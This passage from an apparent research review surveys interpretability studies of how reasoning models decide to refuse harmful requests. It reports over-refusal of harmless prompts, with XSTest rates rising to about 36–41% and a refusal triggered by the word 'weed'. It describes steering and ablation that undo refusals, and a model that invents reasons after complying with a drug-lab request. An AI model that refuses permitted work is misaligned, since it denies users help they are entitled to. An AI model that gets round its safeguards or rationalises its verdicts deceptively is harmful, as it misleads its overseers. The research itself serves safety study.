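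Even a model that passed both tests might have memorised enough combinations, such as "kill" with "process" or "lights", but testing it with unfamiliar facts would make this less likely. A user could describe an invented game in which "poisoning" a player means giving them a blue card, then ask how to poison someone at the table. A second version would keep the same rules but ask about poisoning a person outside the game. If the model answered only the question about the game, and did the same with many other invented rules, its refusals would depend on facts it had just read, which would be hard to explain by a fixed list of cues. But its replies alone could not show whether it weighed severity, intent and benefit, as System B does, or only worked out what the word meant.

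## Whether refusal is settled at once or while the model writes

If a model decides whether to refuse before it writes a word, nothing it writes can change that decision, and any reasons it gives are added after the fact. If it decides while writing, the text can influence the decision, which then takes much longer than one pass through the layers.

Chat models that answer straight away usually show whether they will refuse in their opening words, such as "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure". However, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) labelled 766 refusals from seven models and found 31 that began as if the model would comply, for instance by offering help with creative writing before declining to write fake reviews. The sample included only refusals that the paper's detector of stock openings had missed at least once, so such replies are probably rarer among refusals in general.

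Reasoning models write a trace, often many paragraphs long, before they reply. Researchers can track the refusal signal through the trace, or edit the trace to see if this changes whether the model refuses.

### A harm signal shared across languages

*Decided Upstream, Written Late*, by Kompella and Mahajan, studies Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. Multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a lower-resource language. They might not recognise the harm in the other language, or they might recognise it and still not refuse.

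The researchers used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They computed a harm direction for each language by difference-in-means. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between these directions averaged 0.95 for pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 for English paired with an Indian language. These layers contained relatively little information about the request's language. A probe identified the language with 99.6% accuracy near the start of the network but only 40% in the middle, compared with 17% by chance.

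The model represents harm in much the same way in all six languages, although the signal is stronger in English. The differences in refusal between languages must therefore arise mostly after the model detects harm.

Kompella and Mahajan then compared activations from refusals with activations from compliant replies. The difference was nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. This agrees with the separate harm and refusal directions found in other models, though here too the two directions came from different positions in the text. The difference was also far larger in the last layer than in the early ones, but they note that activations in the last layer are unusually large, which may explain some of the growth.

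### Adding harm once or at every step

Kompella and Mahajan found that adding the harm direction during a single pass made a refusal word more likely at first but less likely at the output. If refusal followed directly from detected harm, the word should have been more likely at the output too. They estimated, at successive layers, how likely the word would be if the model stopped there. Just after the addition, its log probability was 1.70 higher than without the addition, which makes the word about five times as likely. The gain was still 1.62 two layers later but only 0.62 after four.

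Adding the same direction at every step as the model wrote had a much larger effect. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered (95% interval: 50% to 78%) and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model carries out its decision as it writes rather than reading it off in one pass.

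The single-pass result is weaker support for this than it seems, because it measures only the probability of the refusal word at the output. Without any intervention, that probability was about two in 10¹⁷. A model that reasons before it replies may have decided to refuse before it is likely to write a refusal word, and this measure would miss that decision.

Repeating the addition also makes the total amount added much larger and keeps the direction present while the model writes its verdict. To find out whether the text of the trace itself produces the effect, the researchers would have had to stop steering after the trace and let the model reply normally.

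The samples were also small. At the same layer and strength, the main test gave 65% and a separate sweep over layers gave 80%. All the steered requests were in Indian languages.

In the same sweep, adding the direction in later layers worked much less well, which suggests that the choice between refusing and complying forms by about the middle of the network. But the model runs through all its layers again for every token, so the choice could form in the middle layers on each pass while the outcome still depends on many passes as the model writes.

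### Components that push in opposite directions

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers have 128 small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router sends each token through six of them. Kompella and Mahajan used gradients to estimate how much each layer's experts and attention contributed to a refusal word. Nearly all of the effect came from the last layer, where the experts had a score of 9.5 (towards refusal) and attention had a score of −8.9 (against it).

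Because these forces nearly cancel, a modest change to one can alter the outcome. When the researchers weakened the opposing attention, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only one of 35 harmless ones. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. Strengthening the experts roughly doubled perplexity. It stopped compliance in about half the cases, but the sample was only six, and the replies were garbled rather than clean refusals.

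Editing a few attention heads that seemed most responsible made no difference, similar to the weak effect of the single gate head in Phi-4-mini. However, most replies in the editing test reached the length limit before the model had committed to an answer.

Opposing components would show that the model weighs reasons for and against refusing only if the opposition grew when a request contained evidence of an innocent purpose. The study did not measure whether it does, and attention in the last layer could lower the probability of refusal words by a similar amount whatever the request.

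The last layer may also explain the gap between languages. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely associated with harm. The English lists overlapped considerably with the others in the middle of the network, but by the last layer the overlap was no greater than chance. The same signal of harm therefore passes through different components depending on the language, and some of these may be worse at producing a refusal.

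A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar gap, complying with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. It also had a late component that promoted refusal and an equally strong one that opposed it. But it did not write a reasoning trace, so the evidence that refusal develops during the writing comes only from Sarvam-30B. The labels for both models depended largely on another language model's judgement.

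### When different traces lead to different verdicts

Running the same request several times tests more directly whether the decision is fixed in advance. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi had four models write five reasoning traces for each of 2,446 requests, then five replies from each trace. They scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the trace makes no difference, the scores for replies from one trace should vary about as much as the scores for replies from all five. The table shows how much the scores varied, as an average standard deviation.

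| Model | Spread across all traces | Spread within one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall comes from the sample sizes, because five replies are more likely than 25 to all agree by chance. If a model complied one time in ten regardless of the trace, five replies would all be refusals 59% of the time, but 25 replies only 7% of the time. This could explain much of the fall in the first three models, but it can't explain the fall in GPT-OSS-20B, where almost all the variation disappeared.

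Individual requests provide clearer evidence. For a request about identity theft, three of the Llama model's five traces always led to refusal, and the other two always led to full compliance. The model's activations before the first word of the trace are the same every time it receives the same prompt, and the traces differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. So nothing before the first word can have determined whether the model would refuse this request.

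To find when the outcome is settled, the researchers took 32 such requests for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a trace and let the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In the Llama model, the outcome often stopped varying after a single sentence. The model tended to refuse after openings that described the request as another person's question, and to comply after openings in which it took on the task as its own. On the identity theft request, two sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same two sentences had a similar effect on the Qwen model, which had learned from the same teacher.

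Whether the model refuses can therefore be settled as it writes, without much deliberation. In these cases, an almost arbitrary choice of phrasing determined the outcome, and the rest of the trace followed from it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome instead became more certain gradually over the trace.

These 32 requests were chosen because the trace made a large difference. Other requests produced a refusal every time, especially in Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Those refusals may have been settled before the models started writing, or the reasoning may have reached the same conclusion in every trace. Repeated sampling can't distinguish between these two explanations.

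### Predicting the verdict early

Probes can help with requests whose outcome never varies. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained linear probes on a model's activations to predict whether it would refuse a harmful request. They scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a probe finds most of the refusals and raises few false alarms. The probes scored about 50 before the model had written any of its reasoning, and 75 to 80 once it had written all of it. In a similar test, guessing at the right overall rate scored 27. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the model will refuse before the reasoning starts, and more accumulates as the model writes.

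A probe late in the trace could be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, gives this as a reason not to treat a late probe as evidence about an earlier decision. But the written conclusion is unlikely to explain all of this probe's performance, because the probe outperformed GPT-4.1 and human readers who had the full text. Some traces acknowledged that a request was illegal and then led to a harmful reply.

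Early predictions can be misleading too. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) probed a model's activations just before it mentioned a possible answer in the middle of its reasoning. In two model families, the activations predicted the answer the model was about to mention far better than its final answer, but the reverse was true in another setting. A probe for refusal might similarly detect that the model is about to write "this is illegal", which the model can write without then refusing.

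In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal score through the whole reasoning trace. In models with poor safety training, the score on harmful requests rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. The researchers interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment.

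The probe can't establish that, because its training data consisted of refusals of harmful requests and replies to ordinary conversation. Harm and refusal went together in this data, so the score may measure either. It may also respond to the harmful subject during the trace and to the model's readiness to refuse at the closing tokens. The model would then have recognised the harm throughout without ever being about to refuse, which would fit the finding that harm signals persist when refusal fails.

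Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three DeepSeek models, which refused harmful requests well with reasoning switched off but badly with it on. In these models, reasoning seems to undo refusals more often than it produces them. Reasoning can also correct mistakes, as it did for the older Llama-2 model that answered more harmless questions when told to reason first.

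Chen and colleagues used their result to make models settle earlier on whether to refuse. They trained six models so that the activations before the reasoning trace predicted whether a safer model would refuse, and trained them to refuse harmful requests without reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the share that the models failed to refuse fell from 26–67% to 3–7%. We can't tell how much each part of the training contributed. But the result shows that the timing of a refusal depends partly on training, so a refusal settled before the reasoning in one model may not be settled that early in another.

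### Whether the written reasons cause the refusal

A reasoning trace could lead the model to refuse, or it could justify a decision the model has already made. Researchers can test the first possibility by changing the text without directly changing the activations. They can test the second by changing the activations and reading what the model then writes.

*Beyond a Single Direction* did both in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with these results for steering away from refusal:

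| Trace | Steering during the reply | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering | No | 48% |

The last row shows the result of the test that was missing for Sarvam-30B. The text alone reversed almost half the refusals, so text helps determine whether this model refuses. The exact percentages are less certain, because the classifier that scored the replies agreed with human labels on only 86% of a sample of 50.

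However, a trace can affect a model's output without the reasons in it mattering. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models worked towards an answer step by step while writing. A model was right 14% of the time when stopped after two steps and 56% of the time after the complete trace. But when given a finished trace, a model mostly used the answer stated there and did not follow the steps again.

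That study was not about refusal, but the traces in the refusal experiments may also contain a verdict near the end. The model might refuse because the trace includes "must refuse", whatever arguments come before it. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that ordinary traces emphasised ethical reasons and steered ones left them out, but it did not test whether deleting those reasons would change the reply. Replacing the reasons while keeping the conclusion, or the reverse, would separate the effects of the two.

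The evidence that models justify a verdict after the fact comes from ablating the refusal direction. GPT-OSS-20B normally refused a request for help setting up an illegal drug laboratory and cited the relevant policy in its reasoning. After Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the direction, the model complied with the same request, and its reasoning suggested that the user might be a scientist, even though the request asked for equipment that would be hard to trace. The intervention changed the verdict, and the model produced reasons to fit it. However, ablation was less reliable in the four reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, so some of the odd reasoning could come from general damage to the model.

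Models can also settle other decisions before they state them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would use an external tool from its activations before it had written any reasoning. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often committed to an answer internally before stating it in the trace, then kept reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also found that models often reason after settling on an answer. Its tests replaced the trace with an ellipsis or inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer.

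The timing of a decision depends on the task, so these results may not carry over to refusal. In *Why2Speak*, the decision to act or abstain formed late in the trace.

Whether a model refuses and the reasons it gives could also have a common cause. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that steering along its knowledge and safety directions generally made refusals more common and changed the stated reasons. The reasons may not have caused the refusals in that case, but they still gave information about what did.

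### Training models to reason about safety

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a training method meant to make written reasoning part of the decision to refuse. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, a model first learns from examples to recall safety policies and reason about them in its trace. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to a judge that takes safety into account. GPT-OSS-20B was trained this way, which might explain why its verdicts formed more gradually than the DeepSeek model's.

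Later studies of other models have been less encouraging. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found that models could learn a stronger model's reasoning patterns and still retain unsafe behaviour from before that training. A model can therefore write sound reasoning about a policy without the policy controlling what it does.

A model can also reason about policy and still react to a single word. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how STAR-1, a model trained in the deliberative style, refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". This is only one case, and the researchers chose it to illustrate the advantage of their own method.

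*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) provides broader evidence from tests of STAR-1 and another safety-trained model, SafePath, both based on the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both responded safely whenever the harmful request appeared directly in the text. When they had to piece it together from fragments, 45% of STAR-1's responses and 18% of SafePath's were unsafe. The share of harmless XSTest questions refused rose from 1.6% before safety training to 36.4% for STAR-1 and 41.2% for SafePath.

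This is close to what the reflex reading predicts, since the models refused requests with visible signs of danger, even false ones, and often missed danger that they had to infer. Both got their reasoning from a model that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that such imitation may teach the form of deliberation without its full function. They can't confirm this from their own comparison, because GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the DeepSeek models and was also trained differently.
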